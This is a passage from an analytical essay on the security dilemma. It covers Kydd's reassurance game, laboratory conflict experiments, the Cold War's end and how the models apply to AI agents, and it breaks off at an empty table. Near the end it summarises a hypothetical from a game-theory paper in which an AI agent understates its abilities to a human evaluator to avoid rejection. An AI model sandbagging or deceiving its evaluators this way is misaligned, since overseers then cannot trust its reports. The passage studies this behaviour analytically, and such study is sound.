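Other studies test individual steps in the causal chain. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite research finding that exposure to ethnic fighting in Uganda in the early 2000s reduced trust and strengthened ethnic identity. They also cite a study by DellaVigna and colleagues of Croatian villages that could pick up Serbian radio stations meant for Serbs. People in those villages voted more for extreme nationalist parties and put up more anti-Serbian graffiti. These studies support the idea that violence and hostile messages breed distrust. They don't show that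 either conflict began because one side mistook the other's restraint for aggression, since the fighting in Uganda was real and the broadcasts were openly nationalist.

Colombia is the main historical example of a cycle. Its Liberal and Conservative parties fought repeated civil wars from 1851 to 1902, then coexisted fairly peacefully for about four decades. Fear returned in the 1940s, when Conservatives worried that the growing Liberal party would shut them out of power for good. After the Liberal leader Jorge Eliécer Gaitán was murdered in 1948, Conservatives saw the riots in Bogotá as a Liberal move against them, and the conflict grew into a civil war known as La Violencia, which ended with a power-sharing agreement in 1957.

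Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that hard-liners, including the Conservative Laureano Gómez, negotiated this agreement, so peace did not require either side to become more moderate. This fits a model in which types stay fixed and beliefs change. But Jonathan Hartlyn, the political scientist they rely on, also emphasises the leaders' horror at La Violencia and what they had learned from earlier failed negotiations. The leaders may have made peace because war had become unbearable, whereas in the model they would do so because they had stopped treating the war as evidence of the other side's motives. To tell these explanations apart, historians would need to know what each party's leaders thought the other party wanted in the years before 1957.

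## What laboratory experiments show

Historians can rarely establish what leaders wanted or what they believed about a rival. In a laboratory, experimenters can decide what each player wants by setting the payoffs, tell everyone how common greedy types are, and ask the players what they believe. Economists, psychologists and political scientists have used this control to test whether people behave as the models predict. Most of their participants have been students playing for small sums.

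### Kydd's reassurance game with real players

The closest test is by Yoder and Haynes, who had people play Kydd's two-round reassurance game at Purdue University. They recruited 321 participants, almost all undergraduates, for 18 sessions. In each session, participants played both rounds of the game between 24 and 43 times, with a randomly chosen partner each time. Before each game, the computer assigned every player to be either a security seeker or greedy, and told players only their own type.

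In the main round, a security seeker earned $1 for mutual restraint and $0.67 for exploiting a restrained partner. For a greedy type, these two amounts were swapped. Mutual aggression paid both types $0.33, and restraint against an aggressive partner paid nothing. Because these payoffs are those of the earlier example, rescaled so that nobody could lose money, the limits worked out there still apply.

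The experimenters varied the chance that each player was a security seeker (one third, one half or two thirds, which both players knew) and the first-round stakes (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2 times those of the main round). After the first round, each player saw the partner's choice, guessed the partner's type for a 50-cent prize, and stated their confidence in the guess, from 50 to 100 percent. Then they played the main round.

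The theory predicts that two security seekers will always keep the peace in the main round in 14 of the 18 combinations. Yoder and Haynes made the test this easy on purpose, because failure under favourable conditions would be stronger evidence against the theory than failure under hard ones. They had also run trials with low trust alone, in which cooperation was far below the prediction.

| Initial trust | Predicted peace between two security seekers in the main round | Observed peace |
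|---|---|---|
| **One third** | Always at stakes of 0.8 and 1, sometimes at lower stakes, never at 2 | 20 to 40% at stakes from 0.4 to 1 |
| **One half** | Always | Significantly less often than with trust of two thirds |
| **Two thirds** | Always | 54% at best, at stakes of 1 |

Kydd's mechanism did work in the predicted direction. Across all three levels of trust, peace was most common at stakes of 0.6, at just over 40 percent, and much rarer at 0.2 and 2. Greedy players became much less willing to hold back when the stakes rose from 0.2 to 0.4, while security seekers held back about equally often up to 0.6 and less often after that. Security seekers made up less than 60 percent of the players who showed restraint in the first round at stakes of 0.2, but nearly 85 percent at stakes of 2. Players noticed the difference, and a partner's restraint raised their trust more when it had been riskier.

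Intermediate stakes helped even where, in theory, no signal is needed. With trust of two thirds, security seekers should hold back in the main round even if they learned nothing from the first round, but many of them wanted evidence before doing so.

### Why the players fell short

Some of the shortfall arises because when the theory predicts peace every time, any mistake can only lower the figure. In four of the 14 combinations, those with trust of one half and stakes below 1, the prediction also depends on a tie. If every security seeker holds back in these combinations, restraint and aggression in the main round both pay 50 cents on average, so the slightest doubt about the others makes aggression the better choice.

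Cooperation can survive more pessimism when trust is two thirds, but not a great deal. A security seeker who has learned nothing in the first round should hold back in the main round only if the partner is at least 50 percent likely to do so. If two thirds of partners are security seekers, at least three quarters of those must hold back to reach that threshold. A player who expects more than a quarter of security seekers to attack, through fear or confusion, should therefore attack as well, so a few pessimists can give others good reason to be pessimistic.

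Yoder and Haynes allowed for this by calculating the best choice given how the participants actually behaved. Where restraint was still the best choice, security seekers attacked in the first round 43 percent of the time. With trust of two thirds and stakes of 0.6, those who attacked in the first round earned an average of $0.65 over the game, when they would have earned $0.91 by showing restraint.

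The security seekers who attacked were also more pessimistic about their partners than those who held back. After seeing a partner show restraint, they raised their trust by 19 percentage points, compared with 25 for those who held back. They guessed the partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent. Their play also didn't change much over a session. Yoder and Haynes take this as a sign of the worst-case thinking that offensive realists describe. But a player who assumed the worst would not have raised trust at all, so "too pessimistic" would be more accurate.

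Low trust led to more conflict than the theory predicts. In theory, the range of workable stakes narrows as trust falls, but it still runs from 0.67 to 2 when trust is one third. Stakes of 0.8 and 1 were well inside that range, yet at least 60 percent of pairs of security seekers ended in conflict. The small payments may partly explain this. At stakes of 0.8, a security seeker who followed the theory could expect to earn only about 13 cents more per game than one who attacked at once.

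The experiment counts against using Kydd's theorem to predict how often people will make peace, and Kydd needs some such prediction when he applies his models to history. The theorem states what will happen if the players maximise their payoffs, update by Bayes' rule and expect each other to do the same, so only a mistake in the derivation could refute it. If people behave differently, at least one of those conditions does not hold for them.

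Offensive realism, by contrast, conflicts with the theorem as an account of what rational states are forced to do, however pessimistic people are. But it may still describe how many people behave. Even with high trust and the best stakes, two security seekers fought nearly half the time. Because many players in the same position did risk cooperating, Yoder and Haynes attribute the fighting to individual temperament, psychological bias and national culture rather than to the lack of a world government. Those causes vary between leaders and countries, whereas Mearsheimer meant his theory to apply to every great power, whoever governed it.

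### Attacks that bring only safety

The reassurance game included greedy types, so players had a real reason to fear each other. Psychologists have also studied a game in which nobody gains money by attacking. In the original version, which Simunovic and colleagues published in 2013, two people each receive 1,500 yen and can press a button within one minute. Pressing costs the attacker 100 yen, makes the other person lose 1,000 yen and disables the other person's button. If neither presses, both keep their full 1,500 yen.

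In *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017), almost half of the participants pressed a button to attack the other person when both had a button. When only one person had a button, and so had nothing to fear, just one in 26 pressed it. This is good evidence that fear, not spite, caused most of the attacks.

The game is a stag hunt. If each person has an even chance of being faster when both press, someone who wants only to keep the money should press when the other person is more than 18 percent likely to press. Almost half did press, so the participants' fear was justified and attacking was the more profitable choice, but only because the others were afraid too.

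Mifune and colleagues repeated the game with 176 Japanese students, a starting sum of 1,000 yen and a loss of 500 for the victim. The smaller loss raises the limit from 18 to 33 percent, so in theory people should be less willing to attack. Only 19 percent attacked. At that rate, attackers could expect to end up with about 40 yen less than if they had held back, so they either overestimated the danger or had some other motive.

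A Chinese version gave a less clear result. Liu, Song and Li (2022), in *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, tested 140 students and found that 57 percent attacked when both people could, but so did 32 percent of those whose partner was harmless. The instructions described the attack button as a way to stop the other person from causing a loss, which may have confused some students. When students also had a second button that disabled further attacks at a small, equal cost to both people, only 13 percent of those facing a threat attacked, and 46 percent used the second button. Most attackers evidently wanted protection, but some people attack even when they face no threat.

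Jing, Gries and colleagues (2017), in *War or Peace?*, asked students in the United States, China and Japan what percentage of people from each country they expected to attack them. The average answers ranged from 34 percent, for Chinese students facing other Chinese, to 62 percent, for Japanese students facing Chinese. Given the payments, attacking was the better choice whenever the expected rate was above a threshold of 18 to 25 percent, depending on the country. Participants who expected more attacks were more likely to attack, and Japanese students attacked Chinese students 25 percentage points more often than they attacked each other. But the students reported their expectations after choosing, so some may have been justifying their choices.

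Fear motivates attacks less than gain does, at least when attacking offers no protection. *A Study of the Triggers of Conflict and Emotional Reactions* (Caldara, McBride and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with 310 people in which participants could pay $1 to destroy up to $10 of a partner's earnings. Seven percent did so when the partner could not do the same, and 18 percent when both could, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When attackers could keep what they took, 72 percent attacked.

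### An arms race with rockets

Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, introduced a longer game in which either player can wipe out the other's earnings in any round. As many as 80 percent of players struck, though it brought them no money. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, added weapons. They paired 228 Australian students for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12 rounds, players earned money and could spend A$1 of it on a "rocket". A player with more rockets could pay A$1.50 to strike, which took all of the other's past earnings and 90 percent of future ones. Striking with equal numbers destroyed both players, and striking with fewer destroyed only the attacker.

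Players who care only about money should never buy a rocket. A strike in the last round costs money and gains nothing, so nobody will strike then. Nobody therefore needs rockets for that round, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round in turn. The students did otherwise:

| Version of the game | Pairs | Pairs with a strike | Average spent on rockets per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Players see each other's rockets** | 29 | 45% | A$7.22 |
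| **Rockets are hidden** | 29 | 10% | A$7.60 |
| **One player starts half a rocket ahead** | 30 | 70% | A$2.43 |
| **The same, but the players can also trade** | 26 | 27% | A$3.27 |

(Spending is low in the third version partly because many of its arms races ended early in a strike.)

When Abbink and colleagues asked buyers in the first two versions why they had bought rockets, 82 percent said they wanted security, and fewer than 5 percent said they wanted to attack. Yet in the first version, someone attacked in 13 of the 17 pairs where one player gained a visible lead. In the 12 pairs where neither gained a lead, both players bought a rocket every round, spending A$12 each, and nobody attacked.

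The prediction of no rockets assumes each player is certain that the other wants only money and reasons in the same way. That certainty removes the mistrust that creates a security dilemma. Three of the 58 players in the first version struck in the last round, when a strike could do nothing but destroy the other player's money. So few spiteful players would hardly justify spending A$12 on protection. But a player who expects to keep buying rockets for many rounds can save money by striking early, and the other player has to fear this as well as spite. Fear can then spread much as it does in Baliga and Sjöström's model.

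Hiding the rockets prevented strikes because an attacker who turned out to have fewer than his opponent would destroy only himself. In 16 pairs, one side had more rockets than the other at some point, and none of these pairs fought. However, secrecy did not reduce spending.

The 70 percent figure does not show how the results varied with the size of the gap in strength. Chassang and Padro i Miquel argued that inequality can help keep the peace because the stronger side has less to fear. In the third version of the rocket game, 15 of the 21 strikes came when the players were only half a rocket apart, while seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half. A half-rocket lead gives the leader a chance to strike but not safety, because the other player can overturn it in a single round, whereas a larger lead gives both.

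### Shifts in power

Experiments on rising and declining powers also find that people respond less sharply than the theory predicts, and sometimes respond to things that in theory should not matter. In *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang 2022), a rising player made offers to a declining one, who could accept or fight. The theory predicts that the declining player will always fight if its chance of winning is about to fall steeply, and never if the fall is small or the rising player can bind itself to a later offer. Wars were rarer in the last two cases, but by far less than predicted. Letting the players talk beforehand, or play repeatedly with the same partner, also made war less common.

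In Jiang, Villeval and colleagues (2025), *War and Peace*, two players share a sum of money in each of 21 periods while strength passes gradually from one to the other. In theory, the stronger player should challenge the equal split in the first eight periods and the last eight, whether the sum is growing, steady or shrinking. But players fought most when it was shrinking and least when it was growing. Everyone in these two experiments knew the payoffs, so doubt about a rival's type cannot explain the results. The results suggest that some of the gap between theory and behaviour in the reassurance game would have appeared even without hidden motives.

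### From students to governments

The direction of a laboratory effect is more likely to hold elsewhere than its size. The same kind of people played at low, middling and high stakes, so their age or inexperience cannot easily explain why middling stakes worked best. But the 54 percent rate of peace could be quite different for diplomats, or for students playing for $1,000. Yoder and Haynes argue that policymakers are probably more rational than students, which would make the signalling effect stronger in real life and the shortfall smaller. They still think optimists must now show that the shortfall does not apply to policymakers. That is a strong conclusion to draw from an experiment in which a mistake cost a few cents, though it is fair to ask optimists for evidence about real leaders.

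The players also had advantages that no government has. They knew exactly how common greedy types were, saw every act correctly, and played a first round whose stakes the experimenters had set for both sides. Reassurance might therefore fail more often between governments, even if their leaders reasoned better than the players did. None of these experiments tested machines, whose reasoning may go wrong in other ways.

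Governments also make decisions in groups. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, had individuals and groups of three play the button game against each other. Attacks were most common when a group faced a single person. The researchers had expected the most attacks against groups, because earlier studies had found that people fear groups more than individuals.

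## The end of the Cold War as a test

Between 1985 and 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union ended a rivalry that had lasted about four decades. Many of the records from those years are now open, so historians can follow how each government's view of the other changed. The theories covered so far imply different things about what they should find, though their authors did not always draw these implications themselves:

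| Theory | What it implies for 1985 to 1991 |
|---|---|
| **Security seekers can reassure each other (Kydd)** | American trust rises after Soviet acts that a greedy state would have refused, and hardly at all after cheaper ones |
| **Intentions cannot be relied on (Mearsheimer, Rosato)** | American officials remain uncertain whatever the Soviet Union does, and keep competing |
| **The right policy depends on conditions (Glaser)** | Each side holds back once restraint becomes safer or its rival looks less greedy |
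| **A small fear is enough (Baliga and Sjöström)** | The arms race goes on until each side expects the other to stop, which talks might bring about |
| **Old conflicts stop being informative (Acemoglu and Wolitzky)** | One side tries restraint because it no longer treats past hostility as evidence, without needing new proof |

Kydd and the offensive realists disagree most sharply, and most of the evidence bears on their dispute.

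### What the Soviet Union did and what Americans concluded

Trust was very low at the start. Ronald Reagan thought the Soviet Union was bent on world domination and had taken advantage of American goodwill in the 1970s. Mikhail Gorbachev complained in 1985, the year he became Soviet leader, that the Americans promised stability while trying to upset the military balance.

Gorbachev's reforms at home were among the earliest signs of change. In 1986 he released the physicist Andrei Sakharov, the country's best-known dissident, from internal exile. Over the next two years the government let many more Soviet Jews emigrate, relaxed censorship under the policy of *glasnost* (openness), and allowed some private business under *perestroika* (restructuring). Allowing private business was weak evidence of peaceful aims, because a greedy Soviet Union would also have wanted a more efficient economy.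 Relaxing censorship was stronger evidence, because a government planning conquest has more to fear from critics. Officials in Washington were debating by April 1986 whether the country was really changing, but Reagan still said that year that he had no illusions about Soviet intentions.

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres worldwide. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2007), it was the first treaty to let American inspectors onto Soviet soil and Soviet inspectors into sensitive American missile sites. The Soviet Union accepted larger reductions than the United States did. A greedy Soviet Union would have lost weapons that threatened Western Europe, but American intelligence thought the treaty had not reduced the Soviet ability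 to wage a nuclear war.

Yarhi-Milo (2013) reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports for *In the Eye of the Beholder* to study how governments judge their adversaries. She finds that Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, began to revise their view of Soviet aims during 1987, and that Gorbachev's acceptance of American terms on intermediate-range missiles was a major reason.

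Two events in the spring and summer of 1988 persuaded them. Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan, which broke with the principle that the Soviet Union never let go of a communist country. For a greedy state, withdrawal would have meant losing a foothold in Asia, although it would also have meant escaping a costly war. At home, Gorbachev proposed competitive elections with secret ballots, term limits and independent courts to a Communist Party conference, which threatened the party's hold on power. When Reagan visited Moscow that May, shortly after the proposals appeared, he said his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to another era.

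In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million troops without asking for anything in return. This is close to a textbook costly signal, since an aggressor would need those troops to attack Western Europe. But it came months after Reagan had changed his mind, and the American assessment of the military balance didn't change until late 1989, when the Soviet Union had begun to carry out the cuts.

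A greedy Soviet Union would have lost the most from Gorbachev's restraint in 1989. When he let communist governments fall across Eastern Europe, Soviet armies lost the positions from which they could have attacked the West. President George H. W. Bush responded that autumn with more than a dozen proposals for cooperation. Yet five days after the fall of the Berlin Wall, an American intelligence estimate still described the Soviet alliance's intentions as hostile and warned that it might attack Western Europe unprovoked.

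American officials thus drew different conclusions from the same acts. Reagan and Shultz had changed their minds by mid-1988. The intelligence agencies, which relied mainly on counts of Soviet weapons, did not revise their estimates until mid-1989. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense until late 1987, never changed his mind, and wrote in 1990 that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant the Soviet Union had given up its aggressive designs.

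Reagan also gave weight to his personal impressions of Gorbachev, a kind of evidence that is almost worthless in the models. He met Gorbachev at four summits, came to like him, and often cited those impressions as a reason to trust him. Yarhi-Milo's other cases suggest that this was risky. In September 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, concluded after meeting Hitler that Hitler would keep his word.

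### Whether arms control or domestic reform came first

Kydd applied his theory to Gorbachev in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* and again in his 2005 book. In his account, Gorbachev reassured the United States by doing what an expansionist leader would not have done. The INF Treaty was the "first important costly signal", and larger steps followed, many of them unilateral. This sequence fits both the reassurance game and Yarhi-Milo's finding that Gorbachev's proposals in 1985 and 1986 were not costly enough to be convincing. Kydd goes too far in claiming that even the most suspicious observers were eventually persuaded, since Weinberger was not.

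Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2026), in *The Domestic Sources of International Trust*, argue that in the early 1980s the two sides trusted each other too little for arms control to start. Reagan's officials believed the Soviet Union had broken every arms agreement it had signed, and Soviet leaders feared that cutting their forces first would leave them exposed. Soviet domestic reform could begin without trust because its main benefits, such as less corruption, depended little on what the West did.

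Their model adds this idea to a two-round game much like Kydd's. A number, β, between 0 and 1, measures the *independence* of a first-round choice. When β is 0, a state's payoff depends on its rival's action as much as in an ordinary security dilemma. When β is 1, the rival's action doesn't affect the state's payoff. The second round is always an ordinary security dilemma.

In the authors' example, a security seeker gets 1 if both sides cooperate and 0 if neither does. It gets −0.1 if it cheats a cooperative rival and −0.9 if the rival cheats it. To see where the threshold comes from, suppose that a share β of the first-round payoff is what the state would get from a cooperative rival, and the rest depends on what the rival actually does. A security seeker that is certain the rival will cheat then gets β − 0.9(1 − β) from cooperating and −0.1β from refusing. These are equal when β is 0.45:

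| Independence (β) | Cooperation pays | Refusal pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.90 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.52 | −0.02 |
| 0.45 | −0.045 | −0.045 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | −0.07 |

Above the threshold, a security seeker will reform even if it is sure that its rival is greedy. In the notation of the basic game, the threshold is l/(1 + l − g), so a state with more to lose from being exploited needs a more independent choice to reform despite that certainty. With g = 0.5, the threshold is 0.67 when l = 1 and 0.89 when l = 4.

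This also removes half of the "Goldilocks problem", because no reform is too important for a security seeker to risk. A rival is much more likely to notice a change in how a country is governed than the removal of a few missiles. Refusing to reform is also more revealing than refusing to disarm, because a state cannot use fear of being cheated as an excuse for not freeing its dissidents. A greedy state may still reform to cheat later, but only if its rival is trusting enough to make this worthwhile.

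Domestic policy can reveal foreign aims only if the two are related. Goldfien and colleagues find that a moderate correlation is enough, and that the policy need not be liberal. After Park Chung-hee took power in a coup in South Korea in 1961, American officials suspected that he might be a communist agent. His repression of communists helped reassure them. Only Park took a risk at first, since the United States waited to see what he would do before supporting him.

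In the Soviet case, each side reassured the other. Western leaders encouraged the reforms, a policy that would have made them look reasonable even if the reforms had failed. Shultz, an economist by training, discussed economic policy with Gorbachev in Moscow in April 1987. Such conversations helped convince Soviet leaders that a fiercely anti-communist administration did not want to harm them.

There is good evidence that domestic reform mattered. Shultz wrote that Sakharov's release impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest critics. Jack Matlock, Reagan's adviser on the Soviet Union and later ambassador in Moscow, thought that changes in human rights policy did most to convince Shultz that the two countries had compatible goals. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, also saw the reforms as a promising sign for arms talks.

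The evidence that reform had to come first is weaker. Yarhi-Milo notes that neither Shultz nor Matlock regarded Gorbachev's reforms as fundamental before the end of 1987, when he signed the INF Treaty. The changes that most impressed Americans came in 1988. A senior CIA analyst recalled that until that autumn, sceptics could still argue that the Soviet Union would drift back to its old ways. The order of events suggests that modest reforms made the treaty easier to sign, and that the treaty and later reforms then both built trust.

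The theoretical claim that arms control could not have come first also depends on how much was at stake. In the version of the game without independence, both rounds matter equally. With the payoffs used earlier for Kydd's game, reassurance would then require a trust of at least 25 percent, but a smaller first step could work at lower levels of trust. Goldfien and colleagues doubt that governments could find a step of exactly the right size, but this practical difficulty does not show that arms control was impossible.

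### Whether economic decline forced the retreat

Brooks and Wohlforth's *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000) explains Soviet policy mainly by economic decline. Soviet growth had been slowing since about 1960 and fell sharply from the mid-1970s. In the decade before Gorbachev took office, the American economy, already much larger, grew about one percentage point a year faster. Defence took 15 to 20 percent of Soviet output, at least four times the American share. Subsidies to Eastern Europe were growing, and Western companies were sharing technology across borders, which left the Soviet bloc behind. In 1987 the Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers and the United States almost 8.7 million.

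The timing of Gorbachev's concessions supports this account. At first he raised military spending, approved an escalation of the war in Afghanistan and hoped that faster growth would pay for both. By 1988 it was clear that growth had not recovered, and the budget deficit had risen from 2.4 percent of output in 1986 to 8.8 percent. His foreign policy became radical only then. After he announced the troop cuts, the Politburo considered publishing the true cost of defence. Gorbachev objected that people who knew the figure would find the cuts absurdly small.

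Gorbachev's conservative rivals also wanted to spend less on the military and on allies abroad. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that Moscow could expect retreat to restore Soviet power in the long run by freeing resources and weakening the opposing alliance. Wohlforth adds that concern about costs had already made Soviet leaders reluctant to use force in Poland in 1980 and 1981. Since money was much tighter in 1989, he finds their restraint that year unsurprising.

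The Soviet retreat reveals little about motives if a greedy state would have retreated too. Suppose American trust starts at 20 percent. If 90 percent of security seekers but only 10 percent of greedy states would pull back from a position of strength, a pullback by a strong Soviet Union should raise trust to 69 percent. If 95 percent of security seekers and 70 percent of greedy states would pull back during a severe decline, a pullback by a declining Soviet Union should raise trust only to 25 percent. The intelligence agencies reasoned in much this way, treating Gorbachev's initiatives in their estimates as tactics to gain time for the economy to recover.

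In Kydd's game, everybody knows what each type of state would do in equilibrium, so everybody draws the same conclusion from a concession. Officials in Washington disagreed about what each type would do, which helps to explain why they drew different conclusions from Soviet concessions. Weinberger could have updated his beliefs correctly and still learned nothing about Soviet motives if he thought that a greedy Soviet Union would have made the same concessions.

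Decline explains some Soviet acts better than others. Leaving Afghanistan, cutting the army and giving up on Eastern Europe all promised to save a great deal of money. Freeing Sakharov and admitting foreign inspectors to missile bases saved little or nothing, and competitive elections endangered the party. These last three acts were therefore better evidence of motives than their military importance would suggest. They still were not proof, because a greedy state that needed Western trade and technology might have done the same to win goodwill.

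Soviet weakness also cannot easily explain why Reagan and Shultz became less afraid. Yarhi-Milo points out that during the years when they changed their minds, the American defence establishment believed Soviet military power was still growing. Economic decline may explain why Gorbachev made his concessions, and the concessions explain why Reagan came to trust him; both explanations are consistent with Kydd's theory.

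### Whether Soviet motives were revealed or had changed

In the reassurance-game interpretation, the Soviet Union was already a security seeker in 1985 and had to prove it. But Kydd doesn't think it had always been one, because he denies that the Cold War began as a tragic conflict. If he is right about both periods, Soviet motives changed in between. His theory can describe how Gorbachev revealed the change but not why it happened.

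Reagan also thought something had changed. In 1987 he said he had meant his remark about the "evil empire" when he made it, because earlier Soviet leaders had shown that they wanted to expand. Since a new leader may have new aims, Gorbachev's rise to power should have made a rational observer less certain that the Soviet Union was greedy, even before he made any concessions. How much less certain depends on how often new Soviet leaders brought new aims, and American officials had few cases to judge by.

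Scholars disagree about where Gorbachev's new aims came from. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that the "new thinking" on foreign policy resulted largely from economic decline. English, in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, objects that they neglect the influence of the reformers who developed these ideas. The two explanations overlap, because Brooks and Wohlforth allow that material pressure can change a state's basic goals. A government may begin to retreat because it has no choice and later come to prefer peace. In that case its first concessions would reveal little about its motives, even if its later ones were sincere.

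Motives can also change back, which is the offensive realists' main worry. In *The End of the Cold War*, a chapter of his 2021 book, Rosato examines the arms proposals, the INF Treaty and the Soviet retreat, and concludes that each superpower remained acutely uncertain about the other. The slow revision of the intelligence estimates supports him. Reagan's and Shultz's views fit his conclusion less well, although people can trust a rival enough to cooperate without being certain of its aims.

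Domestic reform has an advantage over weapons agreements because it can make it harder for later leaders to reverse course. A later Soviet leader could have rebuilt missiles or moved troops back, but elections and a freer press might have restrained that leader. In his remark about 1988, the CIA analyst was impressed by how hard the changes would be to undo.

### How much one case can settle

Almost any outcome of Gorbachev's policy would have fitted an equilibrium of Kydd's model. If Reagan had dismissed the concessions and continued the arms race, Kydd could have said that trust was too low, that the concessions were the wrong size, or that both sides had settled into the equilibrium in which everyone attacks. Partly for this reason, Kydd does not present his historical chapters as tests. He uses the model to decide what evidence to look for, such as whether an aggressor would have lost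 much by acting the same way and whether trust rose afterward.

Goldfien and colleagues reduce this freedom with a rule for choosing between equilibria. They discard any equilibrium if every type of both states would prefer another. When trust is low and both sides' first choices are independent enough, only equilibria that build trust remain, so a failure to build trust would count against the model. But the researchers had to judge for themselves how independent the Soviet reforms were, how low trust was and how closely domestic aims matched foreign ones, and they did so knowing how the Cold War ended.

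The case counts against the strongest claims on each side. Mearsheimer's view that great powers must assume the worst is hard to reconcile with Reagan's change of mind, which came before American estimates of Soviet military strength had fallen. The idea that a costly signal will convince any rational observer is equally hard to reconcile with the intelligence agencies' response. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's explanation, in which old conflicts lose their value as evidence, also fits the American side poorly, because Reagan still held Soviet behaviour in the 1970s against Moscow and wanted new proof.

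Comparing successful gestures with failed ones gives a better test than studying the end of the Cold War alone. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen 2021) compares nine Soviet attempts at reassurance, including troop cuts in 1956, 1960 and 1988. Bowen finds that cost alone does not explain which ones American officials believed. The officials looked for signs that Soviet leaders were risking their own positions, for example by acting against the military's interests. This would help explain why Gorbachev's challenge to his own party made such an impression. But all nine signals passed between the same two countries, so the comparison cannot show whether other rivals would look for the same signs.

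## Which of the models' assumptions hold for AI agents

Officials in Washington drew different conclusions from the same Soviet acts, and scholars still argue over which of them reasoned well. AI agents might come closer to the players in the models. An AI agent is a system that works through a long task with little supervision on behalf of a principal, the person or organisation that gives it instructions. Two agents with different principals may bargain over a contract, compete for computing power or guard networks against each other, and neither can be sure what the other is after. An agent that meets thousands of others could also score its own predictions and correct them, which a foreign ministry cannot do with a handful of crises. How much of the security dilemma would remain if this made agents perfectly calibrated? (Whether today's agents are anywhere near that is a separate question.)

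### What calibration does and does not prevent

In the running example (g = 0.5 and l = 1), security seekers can keep the peace only if their mistrust is at most one third. Suppose that all of them hold the same belief about how common greedy agents are, and hold back whenever that belief allows it. A security seeker's average payoff is then:

| True share of greedy agents | All believe it is 20% | All are calibrated | All believe it is 40% |
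|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| **40%** | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| **60%** | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

When 20 percent of agents are greedy, calibration prevents the kind of conflict that Jervis blamed on bias, in which agents fight needlessly because they overestimate greed. When 60 percent are greedy, it protects trusting agents from exploitation. But when 40 percent are greedy, calibration does harm because calibrated agents all fight. Agents that wrongly believed the figure was 20 percent would keep the peace with one another and do better, even after their losses to greedy agents.

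An agent can also be calibrated without being well informed. If 20 percent of agents are greedy, an agent that gives every stranger a 20 percent chance of being greedy is calibrated, and in this example it holds back. Suppose each agent also gets a private report on its counterpart that is right four times in five, as in the example based on Kydd's spiral model. Security seekers then attack when the report says the counterpart is greedy and hold back when it doesn't. In 36 percent of pairs of security seekers, at least one side now attacks because of a false alarm. Although the reports are accurate enough to act on, they are wrong often enough to lower the average payoff from 0.6 to 0.41.

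Calibration also does not remove the fear of the other's fear or rule out the worse of two equilibria, because in both cases each side is right to expect an attack. Training may affect whether agents come to expect peace or attack. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding actions that turn out well. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), agents that learn this way independently, with some random error, settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium rather than the one with the best payoff for everyone. Attack is risk-dominant in the running example because g + l is above 1, so such agents could learn to fight even in a world without greed. This result is established for idealised learners, and extending it to agents built on large language models is an inference.

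Training agents separately creates a further danger. One company's agents might practise among themselves and learn to expect restraint, while another company's agents learn to expect attack. Each group would correctly predict its own members' behaviour, but the restrained agents would lose the first time the two groups met.

### When two calibrated agents start from different beliefs

The basic game assumes that each player knows how much the other trusts it. Agents from different companies may not know this. Suppose agent A has worked in a market where 10 percent of agents were greedy, and agent B in one where 40 percent were. Each is calibrated on everything it has seen. If A assumes that B has had similar experiences, A expects peace and holds back. But B's mistrust is above the one-third threshold, so B attacks and A loses 1. If A had known how much B mistrusted it, A would have attacked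 too and lost nothing. A's good record of judging motives didn't show whether it could judge what B believed.

Shared experience would bring the two agents' beliefs closer, but perhaps slowly, because the same behaviour often fits several motives. A developer also cannot simply look up an agent's starting beliefs and correct them. In an agent built on a neural network, those beliefs are a by-product of training, and many different starting beliefs would be reasonable.

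Differing priors can also lead an agent to carry out a threat when neither side wants that. Suppose one agent threatens another with a harm of 10 unless it pays 2. The target will pay if it sees more than a 20 percent chance that the threatener has committed itself to carrying out the threat. The threatener thinks the target puts this chance at 30 percent, so it commits itself. But the target puts it at 10 percent and refuses, and the threatener then does the damage. If both had started from the same estimate, the threatener would have foreseen the refusal and made no threat.

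Developers could agree on a common prior for encounters where a lot is at stake. They could choose, in advance, a rule for scoring how well an estimate fits the evidence both agents have seen, and have both agents adopt the estimate with the best score. Averaging the beliefs the agents report would not be enough, because the target of a threat would gain by understating how credible it finds the threat. Rival companies would have to cooperate on this before their agents met.

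*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) extends game theory to players without a common prior. A MAID is a diagram of what each agent knows, chooses and wants. In the paper's hypothetical example, a human checks whether an AI agent reports its abilities honestly, and can see those abilities directly. The agent wrongly believes that the human sees only its report and wants to reject capable systems. So a capable agent understates its abilities, and the human notices the lie and refuses to deploy it. Each does what seems best given its own beliefs, but the result is not a Nash equilibrium of the real game or of the game the agent imagines.

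Foxabbott and his co-authors prove that such games still have equilibria, but consider these equilibria often unrealistic because they conflict with the assumption that the players know each other to be rational. Theorems about Bayesian equilibrium are therefore a safer guide to agents whose developers have coordinated than to agents whose developers have not.

### How AI agents differ from the players in the models

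The models make other assumptions that fit AI agents less well than they fit governments, or better:

| Assumption in most of the models | AI agents today | Likely effect | Basis for the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
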